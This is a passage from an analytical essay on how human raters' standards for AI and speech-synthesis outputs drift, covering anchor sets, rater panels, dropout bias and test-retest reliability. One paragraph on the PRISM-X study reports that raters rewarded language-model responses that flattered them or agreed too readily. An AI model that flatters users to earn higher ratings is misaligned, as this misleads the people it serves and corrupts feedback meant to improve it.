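The old systems' average falls from 3 to 2, although the listeners' opinion of their quality hasn't changed. Their order stays the same, but A's score doesn't fall, B's falls by one point and C's falls by two, so the gap between B and C shrinks from two points to one. An analyst who didn't know about the modern system might conclude that listeners had become stricter and no longer liked something that C does well.

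Removing weak systems has a similar effect on the ratings of those that remain. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measured this effect by repeatedly cutting the 187 systems by about half, keeping the best each time. This produced four new tests, with 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one.

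In the original test, none of the recordings from the top 11 systems had received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. They still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some absolute sense of quality while spreading their ratings across the scale. Scores fell most for the lowest-ranked systems in each test. The largest drop was 1.28 points, for the system that came last among the 11, which was from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge. A few systems' scores rose, by at most 0.15 points.

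These drops probably overstate the effect of range. The original scores came from Japanese listeners in 2021, but the 2023 listeners were native English speakers, and Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with them. The largest drop also did not grow steadily with smaller tests, as one might expect if a narrower range were the only cause. It was 1.05 points with 93 systems, 1.11 with 46 and 0.89 with 23. In all four tests, the system that lost most came from the 2011 challenge. Systems from one challenge share a training voice, so English speakers may have liked that voice less than Japanese speakers did.

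Comparing the new tests with one another avoids this problem. The system that came last among the 11 had also come last among the 23. Its score dropped 0.89 points in the test of 23 and a further 0.39 points in the test of 11. Both groups of raters were English speakers who answered the same question, so the further drop is better evidence for an effect of range. However, it concerns a single system, and only 24 people took the smallest test.

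Narrow tests also have the advantage of revealing small differences that wide tests hide. In the original data, only two of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly. When those 11 were tested alone, 25 pairs did, with only about a quarter more ratings per system. A wide range of quality also raises correlations, because almost any group of listeners will rank an excellent voice above a terrible one. In the narrowest test, the correlation between original and new scores for the top 11 systems was only 0.42. The high correlations from 2021 are therefore good evidence that listeners still distinguish bad systems from good ones, but a change of taste between similar systems could have gone unnoticed.

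A similar narrowing may be happening by accident as the technology improves. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesis system, had a MOS of 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. They stress that the tests differed in almost every respect, so the figures can't be compared directly. But researchers usually test a system against the best current alternatives, so an unchanged system will tend to score lower as those alternatives improve.

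### How much is due to time

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best representative of each older type of synthesis from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and added four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) note that the older systems kept their order, but that a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The same things happen in the table with the modern system, where standards do not change.

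That doesn't prove that standards stayed the same, because over those nine years many people had become used to better synthetic voices in everyday products. The one-point fall therefore combines any effect of time with the effect of adding four better systems. Separating the two effects requires new listeners to rate the old systems once without the modern ones and once with them.

Le Maguer, King and Harte later ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 test. ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), published by the research institute to which two of the three belong, reports that the MOS was sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems. It describes the MOS as a relative score that researchers treat as absolute. The modern systems therefore probably caused some of the one-point fall, but these findings don't show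 how much of it was due to time.

*MOS vs. AB*, by Camp, Kenter and colleagues at Google, provides evidence on the effect of time alone. They repeated listening tests from the previous year. Each MOS test contained recordings from only one system, so comparison with a better system could not affect the scores. Both runs used the same questions, response scale and roughly 1,000 recordings per test, and listeners could take part in both. On average, scores differed by 0.015 points between the two runs (95% interval ±0.021).

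Standards therefore changed very little in that year, if at all, but a slow shift could still matter over a longer period. The interval includes changes of up to 0.036 points. If the two runs were six months apart on average, a change of that size would be about 0.07 points a year, or 0.65 over nine years. Camp and colleagues chose a short period because they did not expect advances in the technology to lower scores during it.

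Their results also show that chance can easily look like a change in standards. Scores for the same test differed between runs by an average of 0.068 points, ignoring direction. The usual standard-error formula predicted a difference of only 0.024 because it treats all ratings as independent, but each listener rates many recordings, and a severe listener lowers the scores of all of them. When Camp and colleagues resampled whole listeners instead of single ratings, the predicted difference was 0.069. A developer who compares two rounds of ratings with the usual formula will therefore often see a statistically significant shift when only the sample of raters has changed.

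Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, also trace part of the variation to changes in individual raters' behaviour over time. They find that giving each rater fewer recordings makes results more reproducible at no extra cost.

### Choosing what to show with frozen outputs

The speech studies suggest two ways of using a frozen anchor set. A developer can show the stored outputs with the same other outputs on every date, or deliberately vary the outputs shown with them. Suppose a developer's old outputs scored 6.0 in January, when raters saw them among other outputs of the time. In December, the developer randomly assigns raters to two groups. One group sees the old outputs in the same mix as in January, and the other sees them among the new model's outputs.

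| Date and surrounding outputs | Average of the stored outputs |
|---|---|
| January, old mix | 6.0 |
| December, old mix | 5.8 |
| December, new mix | 5.4 |

Only the date differs between the first two rows, so if the outputs don't lose value with age, the fall of 0.2 is the shift in the raters' standards. Only the mix differs between the last two rows, so the remaining 0.4 is a context effect. A developer who had only the first and last rows would attribute all 0.6 to the raters and overstate their shift threefold.

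To learn whether raters have changed, the developer should have them rate the same mix of stored outputs each time, with the same instructions and in separate sessions that contain nothing else. However, raters may notice that everything in the session is old and judge it differently. The developer also can't control what raters have read elsewhere. If better answers at work have made them harder to please, the measurement should include that change, because it is a real shift in standards.

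Measuring the models' progress requires the new mix. Suppose the new outputs average 6.6 in December, 1.2 points more than the old ones in the same mix. The exam correction adds back the full 0.6 and gives 7.2, which is still 1.2 above the old outputs' original 6.0. Adding back only the 0.2 due to the raters would give 6.8 and make the improvement look like 0.8, because the old outputs received their 6.0 without strong competition.

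The correction assumes that the new mix lowered the scores of old and new outputs equally. Range-equalising bias makes this doubtful, because scores can fall much more at one end of the range than at the other. Even the difference of 1.2 points depends on what else the raters see. If the developer adds some very poor answers to the mix, raters may use the lower part of the scale for those and score the old and new outputs more similarly.

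Including a few fixed examples in every session doesn't fully solve the problem. ADAPT recommends MUSHRA until researchers develop better methods. In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of a recording, including a reference and at least one fixed example of known quality. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier experiments in which MUSHRA scores depended on how many good and bad recordings the test contained, even though the fixed examples stayed the same.

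Direct comparisons between two systems depend less than MOS ratings on what else is in the test. When Camp and colleagues repeated tests in which listeners chose between two systems, the correlation between the original and new results was 0.975. The correlation was 0.835 when they calculated the difference between the same two systems from separate MOS tests.

The same problem arises when developers combine ratings to train an automatic judge. Cooper (2025) writes in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* that researchers can't merge scores from separate MOS tests into one larger dataset. She describes one approach that converts each listener's scores into preferences between pairs of recordings, so that a model can be trained on several datasets together. If a listener gave one recording a 4 and another a 2, the training data include only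 the listener's preference for the first. As with pairwise votes, the conversion removes differences in leniency but not changes in taste.

### Rating old and new outputs on one date

A developer who wants to measure progress, and doesn't need to know whether raters have changed, can have one group of raters judge old and new outputs together. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues did this in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), using the best translation systems from the 2007 and 2012 annual competitions. The competitions had switched to ranking systems against one another, so their results couldn't show how much the best system had improved.

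Graham and colleagues recruited nearly 1,000 online workers, who rated one translation at a time by moving a slider on a 100-point scale. Some rated fluency, and others rated adequacy, meaning how well the translation expressed the meaning of a human translation shown beside it. Each batch of 100 items contained roughly equal numbers from each system, so the old and new translations were mixed together. The batches also contained deliberately damaged translations, and Graham and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who did not reliably rate these lower than the undamaged versions. This left about 140,000 of the 220,000 ratings.

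The best systems of 2012 scored only 4.5 points higher than those of 2007 for fluency and 2.0 points higher for adequacy. But they had translated different texts, and the later ones were probably harder. Graham and colleagues therefore had one current system translate both sets of texts and used its scores to measure the difference in difficulty:

gain = (best of 2012 − best of 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

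The current system scored 5.9 points lower on the 2012 texts for fluency and 8.3 points lower for adequacy. The estimated gains are therefore 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points for fluency and 2.0 + 8.3 = 10.3 points for adequacy. Most of each gain comes from the correction. For the adequacy of translations from Spanish into English, the correction turns a loss of 3.3 points into a gain of 7.8.

This correction assumes that the harder texts would have lowered the 2007 and 2012 systems' scores by as many points as they lowered the current one's. The current system may also have learned from the 2007 texts or from translations of them, which would make the older texts look easier than they were and the estimated gain too large. A developer does not need this correction if the old and new models are given the same prompts.

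Raw scores can also mislead in Cooper and Yamagishi's test of 187 systems. The best Blizzard system of 2010 scored 4.27 and the best of 2016 only 3.63, with the same listeners on the same date. The 2016 teams had to work with different human recordings, and listeners' liking for a speaker affects the score of every system built from that speaker's voice, so the lower score doesn't show that the technology got worse. When Cooper and Yamagishi adjusted for each listener's use of the scale and measured each year's systems against that year's natural speech, the best system came closer to natural speech over time, except in 2010.

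Rating everything on one date prevents drift from affecting the comparison, but it also makes drift impossible to measure. In the earlier notation, the ratings of two outputs made five years apart and rated on the same day differ by 5 × (*v* − *a*), where *v* is the yearly improvement and *a* is the effect of a year of age. The slope for the rating date, *p*, cancels, so the estimated gain would be the same if raters in 2007 had been much more generous or much stricter.

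The gain also reflects the standards of one date, and raters in 2007 might have seen a larger or smaller improvement between the same two sets of translations. The original 2007 ratings can't be used to check this, because that competition measured fluency and adequacy on labeled five-point scales rather than with a slider. Graham and colleagues' ratings could, however, be a baseline for measuring drift. If new raters scored the same translations today, in the same batches and with the same slider, the changes in score would show how far standards had shifted since.

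## The same raters asked again

New raters may score old outputs differently from the original raters just because they are different people. A rater panel rules out this explanation by having the same identified raters score outputs again at later dates. It doesn't show why their scores changed, and its results can mislead if answering once affects how people answer again or if some raters don't return.

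### What a panel removes and what it leaves

Suppose a company stores one summary and has its raters score it in January and in December.

| Rater | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5.5 |
| Carla | 4 | left |
| David | not yet hired | 8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The average rises by a full point because of turnover, with the generous David replacing the severe Carla, even though both returning raters became stricter by half a point. Anna scores two points higher than Ben on both dates, but this gap disappears when the company subtracts each person's January score from their December score. The average of these differences, −0.5, is the rater drift.

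In the earlier notation, drift is *t* + *q*, the yearly effect of tenure plus that of date. A panel alone can't separate the two effects. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) proves the same for panel surveys. If everyone in the panel started on the same day, even sudden changes are ambiguous. A drop in the third round could come from something that happened that month or from raters losing patience on their third round. Separating these explanations requires raters who started at other times.

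The sum is enough to convert these raters' December scores to their January standards. But a company that wants to know whether the public now expects more from a model needs to estimate *q* separately, because most users have never worked as raters.

Uneven gaps between rounds can help show whether scores change with the number of rounds or with elapsed time. Suppose raters score the stored summary in January, February and December. If their scores fall by 0.3 each time, the number of rounds seems to matter more than the time between them. If the scores fall by 0.05 and then by 0.5, elapsed time is the more likely cause. This reasoning assumes that both effects are steady, and practice may well matter most at the start. The US Current Population Survey interviews households for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews them for four more. Okubo shows that such a schedule can distinguish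 a constant change per interview from a constant change per month if new households keep joining.

### What has to be assumed

As with any frozen set, raters must not remember their earlier scores. Remembering only the text can also affect their new scores, because a familiar argument may seem clearer than it did the first time. A longer gap between ratings reduces both problems but gives raters more time to leave the panel.

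Raters' earlier participation must not have changed how they judge. Survey researchers call such a change *panel conditioning*. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, interviewed the same people about AI every year and warns that the interviews may have led them to pay more attention to AI, or to rehearse a coherent story about how their views had grown. Similarly, raters may learn to look for originality if the form asks about it. Unlike memory, which affects only ratings of outputs a rater has already seen, conditioning can also affect ratings of new ones.

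Asking the same raters again reliably shows how much the original group changed only if dropout is unrelated to how raters change. The museum panel shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both of its collection researchers left, including one of the strongest critics of AI, so the group could have seemed to grow more favourable to AI without anyone changing their mind. Comparing each person only with themselves fixes that error, but not every error that dropout causes. Suppose four of ten raters become stricter by one point and the other six don't change, for an average change of −0.4. If three of those four leave, the average change among the seven who return is only −0.14. That figure is right for the seven, and a developer can use it to convert their scores, but it understates how much the original ten changed.

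Dropout can even create a change in returning raters' average score when there was no lasting change in the raters. Suppose that at any time half the raters are content and score an output 7, while the other half are fed up and score it 5. A rater's mood in January is unrelated to their mood in December. Everyone takes part in January, but only half of the fed-up raters reply in December. The returning raters' average rises from 6.0 in January to 6.33 in December, because two thirds of those who reply in December are content. More generally, if the chance of responding depends on the thing being measured and changes between interviews, restricting the comparison to people who answered both times doesn't remove the bias. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, traces this point to a 1970 paper by Williams and Mallows.

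Okubo also calculates how much uncertainty dropout leaves. Suppose a developer knows from a fresh random sample how people answer the first time they are asked. If 80% of the panel returns and answers follow a bell curve, the average effect of earlier questioning on the returning members' answers can still lie anywhere in a range 0.70 standard deviations wide. The returning members could be the 80% who would have given the highest scores anyway, or the 80% who would have given the lowest. Further rounds with the same people don't narrow this range without an assumption about how dropout in one round relates to dropout in another.

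It is hard to guess which way dropout will bias the results. According to the research reviewed in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), people who find a survey burdensome are more likely to decline the next one. But one of the studies it covers found less dropout among people who had left a negative comment.

The task and scale must also stay the same, and raters must not learn anything new about the outputs. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 182 of their own chatbot conversations over two weeks, and rated 71 of them again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Most changes in trust were downward, which participants attributed to checking other sources or going back over their options. They had learned more about whether the answer deserved their trust, but their idea of a trustworthy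 answer may not have changed.

### A repeated research idea

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) combined a panel with a stored output. They asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, each participant saw six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, in random order, and rated each one's overall quality from 0 to 10. They also rated eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

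The human-written idea was the same in both waves, and participants did not know that they would see it again. It came from a recently published paper close to the participant's field that the participant had not written. A language model condensed the paper into the format of the AI ideas so that its style would not reveal that the idea was human-written.

The AI ideas came from a system that wrote 100 candidates for each participant. An automated evaluator, also a language model, scored the candidates on the eight criteria. For the first wave, Zhang and colleagues combined these scores using weights they chose. They then adjusted the evaluator to match the ratings 41 faculty members gave in that wave, and used it to select six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave. If the adjustment worked, the second set should have been better.

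The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave. However, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and it had not changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore corrected each participant's ratings with a *difference-in-differences*:

corrected change = (AI ideas in wave 2 − AI ideas in wave 1) − (repeated idea in wave 2 − repeated idea in wave 1)

Suppose a participant's average rating for the AI ideas rises from 5.0 to 5.5 and their rating of the repeated idea rises from 7 to 8. The corrected change is (5.5 − 5.0) − (8 − 7) = −0.5. This is the exam correction applied to one person at a time. The participant's general severity cancels within each pair of brackets. Anything that raises all their second-wave ratings equally, whether practice with the form, a good mood or a change in the field, cancels when the second difference is subtracted from the first.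 The developer therefore doesn't need to separate tenure from date.

The average corrected change was −0.156 points (95% interval −0.766 to 0.454). Zhang and colleagues conclude that scientists' standards drift, and that tuning a system to ratings collected at one time produces gains that don't last.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The evidence that standards drifted at all is weak. The interval for the rise in the repeated idea's rating includes zero, and the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in eight ways, with different rules for removing outliers, and the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points. It was statistically significant in only one version, which left out three participants. Leaving out one participant reduces the rise from 0.44 to 0.31, which implies that this person raised their rating by about nine points on a ten-point scale.

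The corrected result is also compatible with a real improvement. Its interval runs from a loss of about three quarters of a point to a gain of almost half a point. That range includes the raw gain of 0.29, so the study can't show that the gain disappeared. Much of this uncertainty comes from the correction, because one rating of one idea in each wave is a noisy measure of how a person's standards changed.

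Even if the corrected gain were zero, "transient" would be the wrong word. The correction converts the second wave's ratings to the standards of the first, so a zero would mean that the new ideas were no better even by the standards to which the system had been tuned, and there was no gain to lose. Only a shift in taste could make well-chosen ideas obsolete, because a uniform rise in leniency leaves their order unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight participants gave each of the eight criteria.

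The adjustment may have failed because most of the people who judged the result were not those the evaluator had learned from, which has nothing to do with time. The evaluator learned from 41 faculty members, but only 21 of them took part in the second wave. The other 42 participants were postdoctoral fellows, students and research staff, whose ratings it did not use.

The correction assumes that ratings of the AI ideas would have drifted as much as ratings of the repeated human-written one. The human-written ideas scored substantially higher in both waves, so the two kinds were not interchangeable. Highly rated human ideas drifted no differently from poorly rated ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but that comparison doesn't include AI ideas. If reading a dozen AI ideas made participants appreciate a human one more, ratings of the repeated idea would rise while ratings of the AI ideas did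 not. The correction would then subtract a rise the AI ideas never had and make the system look worse than it was. Familiarity could have the same effect, because participants had already read the repeated idea, while many of the AI ideas in the second wave were new to them.

The study had a better anchor for the AI ideas, because some of them appeared in both waves. On average, 2.78 of the six did, since the evaluator ranked them highly before and after the adjustment. Across 63 participants, that gives about 175 pairs of ratings of identical AI ideas, compared with 63 pairs for the human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues counted the repeated ideas as ordinary AI ideas in the main analysis, although these ideas could not have improved, and left them out of a second analysis as a check. Among the remaining AI ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12.

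These averages allow a rough estimate of how ratings of the repeated AI ideas changed. An average rise of 0.29 across all six ideas makes a total of 1.74 points. The 3.22 ideas that were not repeated account for 3.22 × 0.57 = 1.84 points, so the repeated ones must have fallen by about 0.04 points each, which is practically no change. The calculation assumes that overlap was unrelated to the size of the gain, and its margin of error is unknown. Still, it gives no sign that participants became more generous towards AI ideas.

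Zhang and colleagues also had a smaller group of 24 other researchers, none of them faculty, rate the same seven ideas in both waves. Their ratings rose by 0.13 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that practice with the form did not raise ratings. But a general change in standards would have raised these ratings too, so the result is just as much evidence that any drift was small. The table shows how the estimated gain depends on which figure we subtract.

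| Assumed drift in ratings of AI ideas | Gain for all AI ideas | Gain for AI ideas not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.13, from the 24 other researchers | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.44, from the human-written idea | −0.16 | 0.12 |

The first two rows show that the gain disappears only when the human-written idea is the anchor. All these gains are uncertain, though, and the rows don't prove that the system improved.

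Zhang and colleagues used one repeated idea per person to keep the survey to 20 or 30 minutes, and write that more repeated ideas would help separate familiarity from a real change in criteria. They acknowledge that familiarity may have changed the ratings, or that the first wave's AI ideas may have changed how participants saw the human one. They found no significant link between the change in ratings and the number of days between waves, although a slow change in standards should be larger after longer gaps. For future work, they suggest having participants in the second wave rate ideas chosen by the adjusted evaluator, by the unadjusted one, and by one adjusted in the wrong direction. Participants would rate all three sets on the same date, so the comparison would need no anchor.

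### Returning after 22 months

Three weeks may be too short for taste to change much. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to people who had rated language models almost two years earlier. In the original PRISM study in November 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave, then talked to models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In September 2025, 530 of them returned.

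When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though they now had much more experience with language models, which could have changed what they wanted from one. The share who used a language model daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Asking participants whether their old statement still represented them probably favoured agreement, because it is easier to approve a reasonable paragraph of one's own than to write a new one and discover that it differs. When invited to edit the statement until it reflected their current views, 46.8% changed something, so at least 206 of the 530 participants must have agreed that the old text still represented them and then changed it. Many edits were small, and some only corrected the wording. Of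 the themes Kirk and colleagues identified in the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

Raters' ratings can also change when their stated preferences don't. A rater may say in both years that they want clear and honest answers, but expect far more clarity after using better models and so rate an unchanged answer lower. A rater who asks for "friendly and concise" answers both times may also come to care more about concision than friendliness, and their statement wouldn't show that change in taste.

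The study contains signs that what people say they want differs from what they reward. Participants repeatedly mentioned honesty in their statements, but they gave higher ratings to conversations in which the model flattered them or agreed too readily, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length and other traits. An automated grader scored this behaviour on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

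Asking people to rate their preferences again can reveal changes that a question about an old statement might miss. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned, then rated, from 1 to 7, six everyday preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that took place, between two and five of the ratings had changed by at least three points. This figure includes any large changes that would have happened without the experience, and some may be random inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, and where they had only slightly preferred one response, they chose it again 58.6% of the time.

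PRISM-X offers some evidence that people's taste, as expressed in their choices, did not change completely. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to tune a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In 2025, participants compared the opening answers of four models without knowing which was which. They chose the version tuned to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, a version tuned to everyone's ratings 28.5%, and the untuned model 22.0%. What people liked in 2023 therefore still helped predict what they chose in 2025. The tuned versions also wrote longer answers, which explains part of their advantage. Because nobody compared these models in 2023, we can't tell whether the same people would have preferred the tuned versions more strongly then.

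The 530 people who returned may not represent the original 1,500. They were somewhat older but similar in gender and education, and people with similar demographics can still have different attitudes to AI. Those who had become disillusioned with chatbots may have been less willing to talk to four more of them in an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. If so, the true share whose preferences had stayed the same would be lower than 92%. The share could range from 33%, if all 970 people who did not take part had disagreed with their old statements, to 97%, if all had agreed. Okubo's calculation would leave an uncertainty of about 2.1 standard deviations in the average effect of panel conditioning when 35% of a panel returns, even with a fresh sample for comparison.

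PRISM-X can't separate a change in the raters from a change in the outputs, because nobody rated the 2023 outputs again. In 2023, participants rated single responses from 21 models instructed to stay under 50 words. In 2025, they rated whole conversations with four different models. Any change in the average rating would combine the effects of changes in the raters, the models and the task.

The missing ratings would not be hard to collect, because the original PRISM data include the 2023 responses and the scores each participant gave them. Returning participants could rescore some of the responses they rated in 2023, using the original format. The differences between their old and new scores would show how far their standards had moved, provided that the responses had not gone out of date and the participants no longer remembered their original scores.

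## Telling drift from inconsistency

Some of the difference between a rater's old and new scores is random inconsistency and would occur even if their standards had not changed. A developer has to know how much scores vary from inconsistency alone before attributing a difference to drift.

### How much one rater's scores vary

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a person's repeated ratings of the same output agree. A common model treats each rating as the rater's usual rating of that output plus an error, which averages zero and differs from one occasion to the next. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is then the share of the variance that comes from differences between outputs:

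ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + error variance)

The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) is the typical size of the error, in points on the rating scale:

SEM = standard deviation of the ratings × √(1 − ICC)

Suppose Anna's ratings of many outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points and an ICC of 0.75. Her SEM is 2 × √0.25 = 1 point. If she rates one output twice, both ratings contain an error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 = 1.41. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of such differences are smaller than the *minimal detectable change*:

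minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 2.8 points

If Anna gives a summary 7 in January and 5 in December, her inconsistency is enough to explain the drop.

Averages are much steadier than individual scores because the errors of different raters partly cancel. With 100 raters like Anna, the average change has a standard error of 1.41/√100 = 0.14, so a shift of 0.3 points, about twice that, would be noticeable. The next table shows that individual scores can change a lot while the average stays the same.

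| Rater | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Carla | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| David | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

These raters' scores changed by 1.5 points on average, regardless of direction. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people evaluate translations, measures annotators' agreement with themselves in this way. The measure is useful for comparing rating methods, but it would also be 1.5 if all four raters had become stricter by 1.5 points, so an analyst looking for drift has to keep the sign of each change.

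The ICC also depends on which outputs the raters see. If Anna rated outputs of more similar quality, so that the variance between them was 1 instead of 3, her ICC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, but her SEM would still be 1 point. The SEM is therefore the better measure to reuse with a different set of outputs.

Some published ICCs measure agreement between raters rather than the consistency of one rater's repeated ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for nine people who rated language-model responses. That figure measures how well the average of nine raters would agree with the average of nine others. A standard conversion gives about 0.965 for a single rater. If all nine became stricter together over the following year, they could agree with one another just as well as before.

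To estimate the SEM, a developer should have raters repeat some ratings after a gap long enough for them to forget their answers but too short for their standards to change. An SEM from ratings a year apart would include each rater's drift as error, making real drift look like ordinary inconsistency.

### What repeated judgements show

People are more consistent when the answer is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Every rating that changed moved by one point. When the two responses were identical, annotators gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements.

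Choices between two responses can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called one response "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time. Ten people are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the 68% figure would run from about 57% to 79%.

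People may have answered about a third of the pairs differently the second time without changing their minds about any of them. Suppose each person has a fixed leaning on every pair and follows it 80% of the time. Their two answers match if they follow it both times or go against it both times, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases and so reproduces the observed rate.

Studies that look only for disagreements can overstate inconsistency. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the 2023 PRISM ratings for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. In the 44 cases they describe, the two scores differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

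These cases can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because Ghafouri and colleagues had already discarded every pair of ratings that differed by less than 15 points. They acknowledge that the design can't show how common such responses are. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but in many of these pairs the responses were different too. They give an average gap of 23.7 points for all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with that rate because the 136 pairs would need to differ by at least 59 points on average.

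Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point threshold is also low for a single pair of ratings. They chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them are larger than 15 points. The minimal detectable change would be 1.96 × 15, or about 29 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the content and the scores to attribute 25 of the 44 cases to raters who had no real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. None of the categories is for a rater whose standards had changed, so the classification can't separate drift from inconsistency.

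The human data behind HorizonBench are better suited to that purpose. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times, about two weeks apart, and everyone completed all seven surveys. Participants rated 52 general preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food, as well as preferences related to events in their own lives. The general items were the same in every survey. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who rate model outputs, although here they rated their own preferences.

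Inconsistency alone could produce the 17.5% rate that Li and colleagues report for events, because they count rises and falls alike. If each of an event's six ratings had a 13% chance of moving three points or more at random, independently of the others, about 18% of events would have the required two to five large changes. The reported rate also depends on the three-point threshold, rising to 45.7% with a threshold of two points and falling to 6.6% with four.

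An analyst could use the 52 fixed items to check whether ratings of items related to an event changed more than ratings of unrelated items over the same two weeks. The seven surveys also form 21 pairs, from six that are two weeks apart to one that is twelve weeks apart. If preferences drift, answers should agree less as the gap between surveys grows.

### An attempt to separate change from noise

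Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell drift from inconsistency by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Participants could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions.

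Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time. A participant's *response stability* is the share of their answers to a repeated comparison that match their most common answer. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the most common one. Participants were less stable when they found a comparison harder, considered more features, or took longer to answer.

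The 20% figure and the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describe similar levels of inconsistency, because someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives matching answers 68% of the time. Response stability also overstates the consistency of people who have no fixed view. A participant who answered six times by tossing a coin would give their more common answer 66% of the time on average, so they would seem to depart from their usual choice only 34% of the time.

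Keswani and colleagues also measured *model stability*. For each participant and session, they fitted a statistical model that predicts choices from the patients' features. They then gave two sessions' models the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated how often the predictions matched, adjusting for chance. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). This is some evidence of drift, because a constant level of inconsistency would lower agreement equally at every gap. But the effect is small, and the longest gaps always involve an early session and a late one, so the cause could be practice with the task rather than the passage of time.

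Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers | 55 | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have answered inconsistently without their taste drifting. Both groups with stable answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have got tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change, or worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

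The 153 people in the last group are the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that the importance these participants gave to different features changed considerably, but note that their answers may also have been more random. A model with eight features fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so inconsistent answers will make it vary from session to session even if the person's priorities are fixed. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65), as we would expect if inconsistency affected both. The measure of change adds up squared differences between sessions, so it can only grow with time, even if those differences are pure noise.

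Prediction accuracy provides a further test. In the last group, models trained on one session became less accurate as participants answered more questions after it, and the trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Constant inconsistency would make predictions poor but not steadily worse. Increasingly careless answers, however, would also cause this decline. An analyst could check for carelessness by training a model on part of a late session and testing it on the rest. If it were as accurate as a model trained and tested the same way on an early session, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

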